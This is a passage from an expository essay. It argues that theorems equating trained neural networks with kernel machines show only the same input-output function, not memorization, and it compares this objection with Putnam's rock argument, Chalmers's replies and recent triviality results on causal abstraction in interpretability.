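4. Therefore, the theorems give little information about whether a trained model works by storing and matching examples.

The argument resembles Hilary Putnam's argument that a rock implements every program. The version given here combines known results with scattered remarks from the literature, none of which gives the whole argument. The closest is a footnote in *Why Do You Grok?* (Mohamadi, Li and colleagues, 2024), which points out that any learning algorithm counts as a kernel method if its kernel may depend on the training data. Two other papers comment on the coefficients in Domingos's formula, which depend on the query. *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners* (Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2021) does not count his construction as a kernel method in the traditional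 sense for this reason. *On the Equivalence between Neural Network and Support Vector Machine* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) notes that the construction can be much more complex than a typical kernel machine.

The second premise needs the most scrutiny. Four constructions support it, and each leaves a different part of the sum free.

### Free kernel

Take any function f and define K(x, x′) = f(x)f(x′). This score is symmetric. It is also positive definite, because the double sum Σᵢ Σⱼ cᵢcⱼ f(xᵢ)f(xⱼ) equals (Σᵢ cᵢ f(xᵢ))², which is never negative. If f(x₁) is not zero, then

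f(x) = (1/f(x₁)) K(x, x₁),

which is a kernel machine with one stored example. For f(x) = x² + 1 and x₁ = 1, the coefficient is 1/2. At x = 3 the kernel value is 10 × 2 = 20, and half of that is 10, which is f(3).

The choice of stored example hardly matters. Storing the input 2 with coefficient 1/5 gives the same function. So does storing both inputs with coefficients 3 and −1, although the contributions to f(3) are then 60 and −50. Evaluating the kernel at a query requires first evaluating f there, so the similarity score is computed from the answer itself. If f is zero at every stored example, the construction needs f + 1 in place of f in the kernel and an offset b of −1.

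Mohamadi and colleagues use this kernel in their footnote, where f is the predictor the algorithm learned. They exclude it by defining a kernel method as one whose kernel is chosen before the data is seen.

Simon (2022), in *On Kernel Regression with Data-Dependent Kernels*, asks which kernel is best when it can be chosen after seeing the labels. He assumes that the target function is drawn at random from a known distribution. The best kernel is then the expected value of f(x)f(x′) given the data, and kernel regression with it returns the average of all functions consistent with the data, weighted by their probability. No predictor has a lower expected squared error. Between a query x and a training example xᵢ, this kernel equals the label yᵢ times the average prediction at x, so it works the same way as the product kernel. Simon acknowledges that one could use the average directly, without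 the kernel.

Ordinary training can also produce kernels that partly contain the target function. Atanasov and colleagues analyse a two-layer linear network that starts with very small weights and learns a multiple of β · x, where β is a fixed direction and the inputs x are whitened, meaning they vary equally in every direction. Early in training, the tangent kernel becomes proportional to x · x′ + (β · x)(β · x′). The second term is the product of the target function's values at x and x′, up to scale.

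### Free behaviour away from the data

A kernel is strictly positive definite if, for distinct inputs, the double sum in the definition of positive definiteness is greater than zero unless every cᵢ is zero. The Gaussian kernel has this property, so its kernel matrix on n distinct inputs is invertible, and Ka = y has exactly one solution for any list of labels y. In the earlier two-example fit, where the similarity was 0.5, the labels 1 and 0 gave the coefficients 1.333 and −0.667. The labels 7 and −3 would give 11.333 and −8.667, and randomly generated labels could also be matched exactly.

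Some kernels cannot do this. The cubic kernel's function space has four dimensions, so it cannot match arbitrary labels on five inputs. The product kernel can match only labels proportional to the values of f.

This construction fixes the kernel and the centres in advance, but it controls the function only at the stored examples. A Gaussian kernel machine can match a network's outputs on every training example and still differ from the network elsewhere. For example, if σ = 1 and the stored examples are 0 and 1, the coefficients −0.960 and 1.582 reproduce f(x) = x at both. At x = 2, however, the sum is 0.830 instead of 2, and at x = 10 it is almost zero.

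### Free centres

A universal kernel can approximate any continuous function on a compact set if the centres can go anywhere. For the Gaussian kernel with σ = 1, one can see why by placing two centres close together, at h and −h. The difference between their kernels, divided by 2h, approaches

x exp(−x²/2)

as h shrinks to zero. With more centres near zero, one can build x² exp(−x²/2), x³ exp(−x²/2) and so on, and hence any polynomial multiplied by the same bump. On a bounded interval, some polynomial comes as close as desired to f(x) exp(x²/2). Multiplying it by the bump gives a function close to f(x).

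The centres in this argument are points near zero chosen to suit the approximation, so they give no information about what a model retained from its training data.

### Free coefficients

Now let K be any kernel that is never zero, such as the Gaussian, and let x₁, …, xₙ be any inputs at all. Set

aᵢ(x) = f(x) / (n K(x, xᵢ)).

Each term aᵢ(x)K(x, xᵢ) then equals f(x)/n, and the n terms add up to f(x). The kernel cancels, so neither the kernel nor the stored examples need to be related to f. If f(x) = x² + 1 and there are five stored examples, each contributes 2 to the output of 10 at x = 3.

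Domingos's coefficients also depend on the query, but they come from the training run and are not chosen to produce f. The construction shows only that the form Σᵢ aᵢ(x)K(x, xᵢ) excludes no function. Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, find the dependence on x difficult to interpret and prefer to stop at the integrated formula, before dividing by the path kernel. They point out that at each moment in training, the output's rate of change is exactly a kernel machine, because the tangent kernel and the loss derivatives at that moment are the same for every query. The finished network is the starting model plus the sum of these machines over training, and their kernels generally differ.

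*The Quantum Path Kernel* (2022) calls it a matter of discussion whether Domingos's formula covers a wider class of models than kernel machines do. The class is no wider if one may choose the kernel after training, because the product kernel then makes every network a kernel machine with constant coefficients. But if the kernel has to be the path kernel, the class is wider, since no constant coefficient and offset fit the earlier example f(x) = wx + w²x²/2.

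| Construction | Fixed in advance | Left free | Where the sum matches f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product kernel | Stored example | Kernel | Everywhere |
| Strictly positive definite kernel | Kernel and stored examples | Behaviour at other inputs | At the stored examples |
| Universal kernel | Kernel | Number and position of centres | Approximately, on a compact set |
| Query-dependent coefficients | Kernel and stored examples | A coefficient for every query | Everywhere |

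### What a fixed kernel and fixed examples exclude

If the kernel and the n examples are fixed and the coefficients are constant, the possible sums form a space of at most n dimensions. The space of functions on the real line has infinitely many dimensions, so these sums can't represent most functions. For example, no weighted sum of Gaussians centred at 0 and 1 equals f(x) = x on the whole line, because any such sum approaches zero as x grows, while f(x) grows without limit. Adding a constant offset doesn't help, because the sum then approaches the offset.

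Mohamadi and colleagues use this limit on dimensions to prove that some kernel methods must fail at modular addition, in which sums wrap around at a fixed number p. With p = 59, for example, the sum of 40 and 30 is 11. Their proof also uses a symmetry of standard networks, which before training are equally suited to true modular addition and to versions with the numbers' names shuffled. A kernel with this symmetry must fit all the versions equally well, but sums over n examples span too few dimensions to come close to most of them. Such a method can generalize only if it trains on at least a constant fraction of all possible cases, however large p is.

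So the second premise is false when the kernel, examples and coefficients are all fixed in this way. The representer theorem fixes all three, so it doesn't lead to the triviality objection by itself.

*Querying Kernel Methods Suffices for Reconstructing their Training Data* (2025) shows how informative the sum can be under these conditions. It describes a second way to arrive at the sum, without penalizing the norm. If the feature weights start at zero and are trained by gradient descent, every step adds a combination of the training examples' feature vectors. The paper then uses the sum in an attack that reconstructs a model's training data from the model's answers to queries. No such attack could work with the product kernel, because the function x² + 1 is the same whichever example one stores.

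### A formula with nothing left to choose

Domingos's formula has no free parts either. The architecture, starting parameters, data and training procedure determine the path kernel, coefficients and offset, so nobody can adjust them afterwards to fit a given function. The formula therefore avoids triviality by free choice, in which a description fits only because somebody could choose its parts to make it fit.

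A description can also be uninformative because it is equally true of the cases one wants to tell apart, which gives the triviality objection a second form. Domingos's formula holds for every differentiable model trained by gradient descent. Some of these models memorize their examples and others learn a rule, so the formula alone is not enough to tell which kind a model is.

Two very small models illustrate this, and the formula fits both exactly. The first has a separate parameter for each possible input, so that f(x) = w_x. Trained from zero on the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), it becomes a literal lookup table. Its tangent kernel is 1 when two inputs are identical and 0 otherwise, so in the formula the output on each training input comes entirely from that example, and the output for the input 3 is 0. The second is the earlier model f(x) = wx, trained on the same two examples. Its tangent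 kernel is xx′, and it gives 6 for the input 3 because it has learned to double its input.

Domingos's slides, *Deep Networks Are Kernel Machines*, list "True of all models learned by gradient descent" among the main points of his talk. A blog post, *Every Model is Kernel Ridge Regression* (2025), presents the same generality as an advantage because it justifies applying the theory of kernel methods to deep networks. Generality is useful in a theorem meant to apply to all networks, but a formula that holds for all of them cannot be used to test for memorization.

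The problem affects how people interpret experiments. Courtois and colleagues trained a small network on sequences of 64 values, all 0 except for two 1s. The network had to decide whether the central position lay between the 1s. After training on 1,024 examples, it answered correctly on all 2,016 possible sequences. With more than two 1s, networks trained by the same procedure lost precision outside the training set. Courtois and colleagues interpret failures like these as support for Domingos's view that networks only interpolate between known examples. But the formula also applies to the network that succeeded, so it cannot explain why the others failed.

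### Networks that memorize first and generalize later

A single network can also memorize first and generalize later. Mohamadi and colleagues credit this discovery to a 2022 paper by Power and colleagues, who trained transformers on small algorithmic tasks such as modular addition. The networks first learned to answer every training example correctly but did badly on unseen examples. Much later in training, they began to answer the unseen examples correctly too. Researchers call this delayed generalization grokking.

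Domingos's formula applies at whatever time T training stops. For a network learning addition, it describes both the early network, which has fitted its training pairs and can do little else, and the later one, which can add pairs it never saw. In both cases the output is the starting model's output plus a sum over the same training examples.

There is one technical complication. Grokking experiments often penalize large weights, and the penalty adds a term to the derivation that belongs to no training example. The effect is mild in the networks that Mohamadi and colleagues study, where multiplying every weight by c multiplies the output by c³. If the penalty is λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights, the extra term is −3λf(x), and integrating gives

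f_T(x) = e^(−3λT) f₀(x) − Σᵢ ∫ e^(−3λ(T−t)) ℓ′ᵢ Kₜ(x, xᵢ) dt.

The output is still a sum over examples, but older contributions fade. Chen and colleagues derive similar dynamics for networks with a penalty on the last layer. Mohamadi and colleagues penalize the largest weight, which adds a term that doesn't simplify in this way.

Mohamadi and colleagues later measured the tangent kernel of two-layer networks through both stages of training. It barely changed until the network had fitted the training data, then changed drastically. This matches their theory, in which a network whose kernel stays nearly constant behaves like a kernel method with a fixed kernel, which can fit the training set but cannot generalize without training on a constant fraction of all cases. Once the kernel changes, that limit no longer applies. They prove that networks that fit the data with small weights generalize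 from a fraction of the cases that shrinks as p grows. Starting with smaller weights reduced the delay, and in some runs removed it.

*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) credits Nanda and colleagues (2023) with identifying, in transformers, the rule that the networks learn. Roughly, the network represents each number as an angle on a circle and combines the angles, so the wrap-around happens automatically. The rule also works for pairs outside the training set.

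Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, then found grokking in kernel machines, with no neural network and no gradient descent. Their method, the Recursive Feature Machine, repeats two steps:

- It fits an ordinary kernel machine exactly to the training data, using a kernel that contains a matrix M. One version is K(x, x′) = (xᵀMx′)².
- It computes how strongly the fitted function responds to changes in each direction of the input, averages this over the training examples, and uses the result to update M.

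Every round produces a kernel machine in the strict sense, with constant coefficients and centres at the training examples, and every round has zero training error. With p = 61, accuracy on unseen pairs stayed near zero for the first eight rounds and then rose sharply to 100 percent. Only the matrix M and the resulting coefficients changed between rounds.

This result extends the second form of the objection beyond Domingos's formula. Even when the coefficients are constant and the kernel is genuine, the form of the sum does not show whether a machine has learned to add. The training error does not show this either, because it is zero in every case.

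### The same form with different kernels

Defenders of the kernel description can reply that these models share the form of the sum but have different kernels. The lookup table's kernel is nonzero only when two inputs are identical, while the kernel of f(x) = wx is nonzero for any two nonzero inputs. Machine Learning Times' *Gradient Descent Models Are Kernel Machines (Deep Learning)* notes that the formula puts a deep network's nonlinearity into the kernel. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) develops the idea for "nearly-kernel methods", models whose features change somewhat during training. Their predictions still have the form of a kernel prediction, with a "trained kernel" that includes what they learn about representing the data.

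Experiments support the reply. Atanasov and colleagues trained a two-layer network on 1,000 whitened images of handwritten 0s and 1s, then ran kernel regression on the same images with the network's tangent kernel. The regression closely matched the network's predictions on new images when it used the kernel from the end of training, but not when it used the kernel from the start. The stored examples and labels were the same both times, so the difference came from the kernel. With unwhitened data, however, the network's output differs from that of any kernel machine that uses the final tangent kernel.

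In modular addition, we can see what the kernel learns. The Recursive Feature Machine encodes each number as a list of 0s with a single 1, and its matrix M starts as the identity. At first, the squared kernel therefore gives two pairs of numbers a similarity of 4 if they are identical, 1 if they agree in one position, and 0 otherwise. The pairs (3, 5) and (4, 4) have a similarity of 0 even though their sums are equal.

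Mallinar and colleagues found that, by the end, M has blocks whose entries are constant along each diagonal. For addition, the score of (a, b) against (a′, b′) then includes one term that depends on a − b′ and another that depends on a′ − b. Modulo p, these two differences are equal exactly when the pairs have the same sum. Squaring the score multiplies the two terms together, and the product is on average largest when the differences match, so the kernel becomes sensitive to whether two pairs have the same sum. Ordinary kernel machines learned modular arithmetic easily when Mallinar and colleagues gave them random features with this diagonal structure, so the structure seems to be enough for learning the task.

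A defender of the memory view could fairly describe the final machine's formula as retrieval, since it gives more weight to stored pairs with the right sum. But computing the similarity between a new pair and a stored one now involves most of the computation needed for addition, and the first kernel machine could not add even though it had the same stored pairs.

The reply therefore answers the objection only for those who go on to examine the kernel. It doesn't support concluding that a network memorizes because it is a kernel machine, since networks that don't memorize are kernel machines too.

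Examining the kernel also requires care, because some of its properties follow automatically from the network's success. Courtois and colleagues show that if a network's last layer is linear, its tangent features contain enough to reproduce the network's output as a weighted sum. If the network classifies every training example correctly, a flat boundary in the space of tangent features must therefore separate the classes. They trained a standard linear classifier on the tangent features of a network with perfect accuracy, and it also reached 100 percent. The training examples would have been just as separable if the network had memorized random labels.

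## The model for the objection: arguments that a rock implements every program

The triviality objection to kernel descriptions has the same form as an older argument in the philosophy of computation about implementation, the relation between a physical system and a computation it carries out. A laptop implements a word processor, and most people would deny that the desk under it does. Hilary Putnam (in *Representation and Reality*, 1988) and John Searle (in work published in 1990 and 1992) argued that the usual account of implementation doesn't support this distinction, because almost any object meets the account's conditions for almost any program.

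*Computation in Context* (2024) sets out the simple mapping account. A physical system implements a computation if we can pair its states with the computation's states so that the physical changes mirror the formal ones. The account is attractive because it relies only on the familiar idea of a structure-preserving map and covers many kinds of computation.

Many cognitive scientists explain thought in terms of the computations the brain implements, and some philosophers hold that anything implementing the right computation has a mind. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, points out that if a rock implements every computation, the second view implies that the rock has a mind. Putnam concluded that computation cannot be the foundation of a theory of mind.

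### Putnam's rock

Putnam's argument uses finite-state automata. An automaton of this kind is a list of states with a rule for which state follows which. His own example alternates between two states, but three show the method better. Let the automaton go from A to B, from B to C, and from C back to A, and let a rock lie on a table from 12:00 to 12:07. The construction has four steps:

1. Consider the rock's total physical state at each moment, in perfect detail. Putnam argues that an ordinary object is never in the same total state twice, because changing radiation and gravity from its surroundings always reach it.
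2. Let s₁ be the set of total states that the rock passes through in the first minute, s₂ the set for the second minute, and so on up to s₇. Since no total state recurs, the sets do not overlap.
3. Define three broader states. The rock is in state a when it is in s₁, s₄ or s₇, in state b when it is in s₂ or s₅, and in state c when it is in s₃ or s₆.
4. Pair a with A, b with B and c with C.

The rock then goes through a, b, c, a, b, c, a, which matches the automaton's sequence. Grouping the same seven sets differently makes the rock implement an automaton that goes from A to B to C and stays there.

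| Minute starting | Rock's state | Automaton that cycles | Automaton that stops at C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | s₁ | A | A |
| 12:01 | s₂ | B | B |
| 12:02 | s₃ | C | C |
| 12:03 | s₄ | A | C |
| 12:04 | s₅ | B | C |
| 12:05 | s₆ | C | C |
| 12:06 | s₇ | A | C |

Sprevak (2012) notes in *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation* that accepted physical states also group different conditions together, so this grouping alone doesn't show that "s₁, s₄ or s₇" is not a real physical state. Many different arrangements of particles give a rock the same electric charge, and a computer's states group electrical signals in different components. Chalmers doesn't reply to the objection by denying that such states are real, because he doubts that anyone can draw an objective line between natural and unnatural states that would support this reply.

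The argument is weaker for automata with inputs and outputs. Putnam accepts that one cannot pair inputs and outputs with physical events arbitrarily, so he claims only that any system with the right input-output behaviour implements every automaton with that behaviour. Chalmers shows why this weaker claim would still matter. One machine might output zero whatever number it receives, while another works out whether the number is prime and then outputs zero in either case. Their outputs are identical, so on Putnam's account anything that implements the simple machine also implements the prime tester. A theory that explains minds by their internal computations would then be no different from one based only on behaviour.

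### Searle's wall

Searle's argument is less formal. In Sprevak's retelling, a desktop computer runs Microsoft Word because its electrical activity has a certain structure, and a machine made of brass wheels with the same structure would run Word too. The brick wall behind the computer contains more than 10²⁵ atoms, all in motion. Searle claims that some pattern in this motion almost certainly has the structure of Word. He concludes that the wall runs Word, and that whether something computes depends on how an observer chooses to interpret it.

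Searle doesn't produce the pattern, however, and an appeal to the number of atoms works only for large objects. Putnam's construction avoids both weaknesses because it specifies the pattern and needs only a system that never repeats a total state.

### Transitions that did not occur

Chalmers replies that Putnam's mapping covers only what happened to the rock in those seven minutes. To implement an automaton, a system must change state reliably. If it were in a state paired with A, it would have to move to one paired with B, however it had reached the first state. Nothing guarantees that the rock would do this, because slightly different conditions at 12:01 might have put it in a state outside all seven sets.

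An automaton may also have states that a particular run never reaches. Suppose the cycling automaton has a fourth state, D, which leads to A. No state of the rock during the seven minutes is paired with D. Putnam has matched one run of the automaton, but the automaton also has rules for other runs. Chalmers compares the rock to a videotape of his life, which could go through the same sequence of states as he did without being a cognitive system.

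He then shows that this reply is not enough. His example is a rock with a watch strapped to it, along with a dial that stays wherever someone sets it. [3, 1] means the watch's third state with the dial at 1. With the dial at 1, the mapping pairs [1, 1], [2, 1], [3, 1], [4, 1] with A, B, C, A, and so on. With the dial at 2, it pairs [1, 2], [2, 2], [3, 2], [4, 2] with D, A, B, C, and so on. If the dial had been at 2 when the watch started, the system would have gone from D to A, as the rule requires. The watch is reliable, so every other transition would also follow the rule.

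In this way, any system with a clock and a dial implements every automaton that has no inputs, as long as the clock never runs out of states. Most physical systems contain something that works as a clock and something that works as a dial. Chalmers accepts this result but argues that automata without inputs have too little structure to describe a mind, because their states form little more than a few sequences that end in loops.

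A watch is not enough once the automaton takes inputs, because a watch goes through the same states whatever input arrives. Chalmers replaces it with what he calls an input memory, a part that enters a different state for every possible sequence of inputs, such as a tape recorder that keeps everything. Any system with an input memory, a dial and the right input-output behaviour implements every automaton with that behaviour. So the machine that always outputs zero implements the prime tester once someone attaches a recorder and a dial to it. Chalmers finds this counterintuitive but sees no way to avoid it for automata of this type.

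Chalmers adds that the result may apply to a giant lookup table that lists an output for every series of inputs. Such a table might implement every automaton with the same behaviour, including ones that calculate their outputs. Because a real table is finite, whether it does so depends on whether the transitions are allowed to fail where the list ends. So for simple automata, even a requirement about transitions that never occurred may not distinguish looking up an answer from calculating it.

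### Separate parts

Chalmers's final answer uses a different kind of automaton, the combinatorial state automaton, whose state is a list of components. Each component's next value can depend on the current values of the others. To implement one, a system must have a distinct physical region for each component, and the regions must affect one another as the automaton's rules specify.

A small example shows why recording the inputs no longer helps. Take an automaton with two components, p and q, each 0 or 1. At every step, p becomes 1 if p and q differ and 0 if they are equal, while q stays the same. Suppose the region for p records only its own history. If p is 1, its next value should be 1 when q is 0 and 0 when q is 1. But the region goes into the same physical state in both cases, and that state cannot stand for both values.

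The trick works again only if every region records the history of every other region, which makes the system grow very quickly. With three components, it triples in size at each step, so after 100 steps it is about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger. Chalmers concludes that no physically realistic system implements a complex automaton this way. He still thinks his definition should exclude such a system, and suggests requiring a single uniform mechanism behind each transition, but leaves the details open.

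Chalmers also concedes that his condition on regions may be too strict. A computer with virtual memory moves a value from place to place, so no fixed region holds it. Without some such condition, however, the requirements are no stronger than those for simple automata. Even with it, every system implements an automaton with one state, and most implement one with two. Chalmers doesn't mind this, since very few systems implement a given complex automaton. On his account, Searle's wall almost certainly does not run a word processor, and an observer's interests don't determine which systems do.

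### The price of a stricter account

Sprevak says an account of implementation should be clear, block the triviality arguments, and explain computation without appealing to anyone's beliefs or interests. He argues that Chalmers's account cannot do all three.

Sprevak argues partly from a distinction that he credits to Zenon Pylyshyn's 1984 work on cognitive science. Two computations are weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same method to produce them. Chalmers says that one can translate any other computing formalism into combinatorial state automata and apply his definition to the translation. Sprevak replies that the translation preserves the outputs but can lose the method.

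His main example is the Turing machine, which has a head that follows rules and a tape that holds data. A combinatorial state automaton puts both into one long list of components without marking which is which. A Turing machine's head also has to pass every intervening square to get from square 1 to square 15,000, while any component of the automaton can affect any other in one step. Adding labels to the automaton could restore these features, but other designs, such as quantum computers, need different and incompatible labels, so the account loses the generality that made it attractive.

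Sprevak concludes that richer accounts of implementation defeat the triviality arguments, but with drawbacks that vary by account. *Computational Implementation* (2016) treats physical realization as a basic concept and leaves it undefined, on the grounds that concepts such as cause and knowledge resist definition too. This leaves Putnam no definition to exploit, but Sprevak wants the foundations of cognitive science to explain implementation in terms of something else. Philosophers who require a computer's states to represent something must first supply a theory of representation.

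Shagrir (2012), in *Computation, Implementation, Cognition*, argues that even accounts designed to avoid Putnam's conclusion are consistent with a weaker one, that some physically possible systems implement several different complex automata at once. Finding one computation in a system therefore doesn't show that it is the only one there.

Paul Schweizer prefers to accept the simple mapping account of implementation. In *Triviality Arguments Reconsidered* (2019), he observes that defenders of computational theories of mind generally add constraints to implementation because they assume that the simple account would ruin those theories. He rejects this assumption because the step from "the rock implements every program" to "the rock has a mind" also requires the premise that implementing the right program is enough for a mind. Without that premise, the rock can implement every program and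 still have no mind. But the word "implements" then carries little information, and something else has to explain why one computational description of a brain is more useful than another.

### The same argument for neural networks

Researchers who study how neural networks work internally now face a testable version of this problem. To determine whether a network uses a particular algorithm, many of them use a method called causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing one of the algorithm's variables has the same effect on the output as a corresponding change inside the network.

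In a common test task, a network receives two pairs of objects and must output yes if both pairs match or both differ, and no otherwise. One algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. Suppose the first pair matches and the second does not, so the correct output is no. Replacing the first pair's result with the result from another trial, in which the first pair differed, changes the algorithm's output to yes. The researcher makes the equivalent change in the network by copying some activations from the other trial, and checks whether the network also outputs yes. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of such swaps for which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

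Networks usually spread a variable over many neurons, so researchers first redescribe a layer's activations in new coordinates, using a function called an alignment map. Earlier work used only a rotation to find the algorithm for comparing pairs in a trained network, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be a rotation, or even linear.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with no limit on the map, causal abstraction excludes almost nothing. Their theorem has five assumptions:

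- The possible inputs form a countable set, as strings of text do.
- Every layer retains enough information to identify the input.
- From every layer, some activations would lead to each possible output.
- The network has a neuron for every variable of the algorithm, in a suitable order, and a spare neuron in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, every algorithm that solves the task is a causal abstraction of the network. The proof relies on the information each layer retains, from which an unrestricted map can compute the value each variable should have. The map puts each value in its own coordinate and records everything else in the spare coordinates. After a swap, it converts the altered coordinates back into activations that make the network produce the required answer. The record serves the same purpose as the input memory in Chalmers's argument. Because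 the network must already solve the task, the theorem corresponds to Putnam's claim about systems with the right behaviour, not his claim about rocks.

The experiments go beyond the theorem because they include networks that cannot do the task. Sutter and colleagues gave language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters, sentences to complete, such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records the order in which the two names appear. With a flexible nonlinear map, the accuracy was 100 percent even for models with random weights. In such cases, the map must supply much of the ability that the test seems to reveal in the model.

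Results with simpler maps depended more on the model. For the largest Pythia model, linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only after the model was fully trained, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own. Sutter and colleagues do not conclude from this that models represent information linearly, because they cannot justify the inference formally. A map may also exist without anyone being able to find it. For one algorithm for the pairs task, which copies the first object before doing anything else, even the flexible maps stayed at around 50 percent. In the name task, accuracy was low when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in the map's training data.

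### Implementation and explanation

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, compare this theorem with Putnam's argument and call the theorem an even stronger triviality argument. They consider three ways to block it: allowing only a narrow class of maps, requiring maps to be natural, and using an independent theory of what internal states represent. They argue that each needs support from outside their view of causal explanation, on which explaining a system means showing how people could control it and what would happen if things were different. On this view, even a contrived map is acceptable, because it specifies exactly how to change the network to get the effect the algorithm predicts.

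They also see a positive side to such theorems. Other results show that any agent that behaves in a certain way must contain a matching internal structure, and people usually treat those results as discoveries about agents. One could read the 2025 theorem the same way, as a method for controlling a network using any suitable algorithm.

Geiger and colleagues therefore accept the liberal notion of implementation, but they deny that every true claim of implementation explains much. Their examples include a circuit for the pairs task that never compares the second pair. It compares the first pair, computes the final answer from all four objects in a single step, and copies the answer to its output. Anyone who knows the final answer and the result for the first pair can work out whether the second pair matches, so the circuit implements the three-comparison algorithm under a suitable map. But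 imitating a change in one of the algorithm's comparisons may require replacing the rule the circuit uses to compute its answer. Few people would explain the circuit's success by saying that it compares each pair.

Geiger and colleagues can't see what more an explanation would need for a single device with a fixed list of inputs. But researchers usually want to predict what a system will do with new inputs or after more training. Suppose a child succeeds at the pairs task with shapes and faces. If the child compares the items in each pair and then compares the results, the same method should work for a pair of arrows, provided the child can tell up from down. If the child fails with arrows, the explanation was wrong or too broad. A good mapping supports such predictions because it picks out states that the system uses when it handles something new.

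The low accuracy on unfamiliar names fits this proposal, since a map that works only for the names used to build it is little evidence of how the model handles names. But the proposal gives no general rule for choosing maps. Geiger and colleagues expect the right restrictions to differ between kinds of system and between tasks.

Requiring simple maps is not enough either. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes spurious matches that linear maps can produce. Its thought experiment adds one neuron to a language model. The neuron records whether a sentence's subject is masculine or feminine, but it has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect the output. A direction elsewhere in the same layer controls whether the next verb is singular or plural.

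Suppose the first coordinate is the idle neuron and the second is the direction for verbs, with positive values giving a plural verb. A sentence about a man might have activations (−1, −0.5) and a sentence about a woman (1, −0.5), so the model gives both a singular verb. We then replace the first sentence's value along the diagonal, halfway between the two axes, with the second sentence's value. This adds (1, 1) to the first sentence's activations, moving them to (0, 0.5), and its verb becomes plural. The model has no rule linking the subject's gender to the verb's number, but the swap makes it look as though gender controls number.

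Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that a linear map can produce this effect whenever one direction separates the inputs, another controls the output, and the activations are far enough apart. A similar theorem covers rotations under stricter conditions. In experiments, they used a rotation followed by a linear adjustment of two coordinates and found the false link between gender and verbs in a real language model.

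A more worrying example concerns addition, where researchers had thought the proposed variable plausible. A model that computes 27 + 64 = 91 might use an internal variable for carrying the one, and changing that variable should lower the answer to 81. The experimenters found two dimensions in the language model Llama 3.1 8B that let them change answers in this way. Yet deleting those dimensions lowered accuracy on addition only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent. This is strong evidence that the model normally makes little use of them, but not proof, because language models sometimes compensate for deleted parts. The example shows how a mapping can pass every swap and still misdescribe the normal computation.

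### The arguments part by part

The kernel objection can now go beside the two arguments about implementation.

| | Rock and automaton | Network and algorithm | Model and kernel sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the description has to match | A sequence of physical states | Answers after changes to hidden activations | The model's outputs |
| What one may choose freely | How to group physical states | The alignment map | The kernel, the centres or the coefficients |
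| What would count as failure | A change of state that breaks the automaton's rule | A swap that gives the wrong answer | An input where the sum and the model differ |
| What makes failure likely | Requiring unobserved transitions and separate parts | Limiting the map and testing it on new inputs | Fixing the kernel and examples in advance |

In all three cases, the person building the description has so much freedom that they can do the computation themselves and then attribute it to the system. To group the rock's states, one must first run the automaton and note which state comes next. A flexible alignment map can learn to solve the task itself. The product kernel already contains the model's outputs.

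The arguments about rocks and kernels differ in how easily a description can fail. Putnam's grouping works for every system that never repeats a state, and Chalmers needed several attempts to find conditions that most systems do not meet. A kernel description can fail once the kernel and the examples are fixed and the coefficients are held constant.

The one-state automaton is a better model for Domingos's formula than Putnam's rock is, because the formula involves no free choice. Every system implements that automaton without an observer having to invent a clever grouping of its states, but the description is uninformative because it is true of everything.

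### One function or one computation

The main difference between the arguments is that a kernel equivalence relates two ways of writing one function, while implementation concerns a system's causal organization, meaning which parts it has and how they affect one another. In Pylyshyn's terms, the kernel theorems establish weak equivalence between a trained model and a sum over its examples. The claim that the model works by storing and matching the examples is a claim of strong equivalence, which the theorems don't establish.

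The earlier model f(x) = wx learned w = 2 from two examples. It doubles its input in one step, and no part of the running model holds the separate contributions that the formula lists. For any query x, those contributions are 0.4x and 1.6x. Lowering w from 2 to 1.8 has the same effect as lowering the first contribution to 0.2x or the second to 1.4x. Because w is the only number to change, nobody can vary the contributions independently, so the model fails Chalmers's condition on separate parts. A program that stored both examples and added up their contributions would meet the condition and give identical answers.

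Chalmers's reply defends computational explanation against Putnam by showing that a rock does not implement a complex program, but it undermines the inference from a kernel formula to memory by showing how much evidence is missing. A critic of that inference also has less to prove than Putnam did. Putnam had to argue that a bare mapping is enough for implementation, which most of his opponents deny. The critic needs to show only that two systems can compute the same function by different methods, as the prime tester illustrates.

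A defender of the memory view could adopt the liberal notion of implementation, which removes the distinction between weak and strong equivalence. If a network meets the assumptions of the 2025 theorem, it implements every algorithm that gives the same answers, and one of those might score the query against each training example and add up the results. The theorem requires a neuron for every variable, so an algorithm with a separate variable for each example would not fit a network trained on more examples than it has neurons. Even where the algorithm does fit, the memory view gains no advantage, because by the same theorem a large enough network also implements an algorithm that computes features and never refers to an example.

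## The reply from naturalness: only some kernels count

Defenders of the kernel description can reply that the triviality objection relies on contrived kernels. Nobody would offer f(x)f(x′) as a measure of similarity unless they already had f and wanted to write it as a kernel machine. The fact that every function has such a kernel is therefore weak evidence about the Gaussian kernel or the kernels of neural networks. On this reply, learning that a model equals a kernel machine is informative as long as the kernel is natural.

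The reply needs a test of naturalness that doesn't depend on whether one likes the result. Proposals to allow only natural alignment maps need one too.

### Natural properties

Philosophers have discussed naturalness mainly as a feature of properties. Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, starts from a notion on which any class of things, however miscellaneous, is a property. Any two things then share infinitely many properties and differ in infinitely many others, so counting shared properties can't measure resemblance. In Lewis's words, "too much structure is no better than none". For example, four objects form 16 classes, including the empty one, and any two of the objects share exactly four of these classes. The number of shared classes is a kernel, since it is the inner product of the two objects' membership lists, but it makes every pair equally similar.

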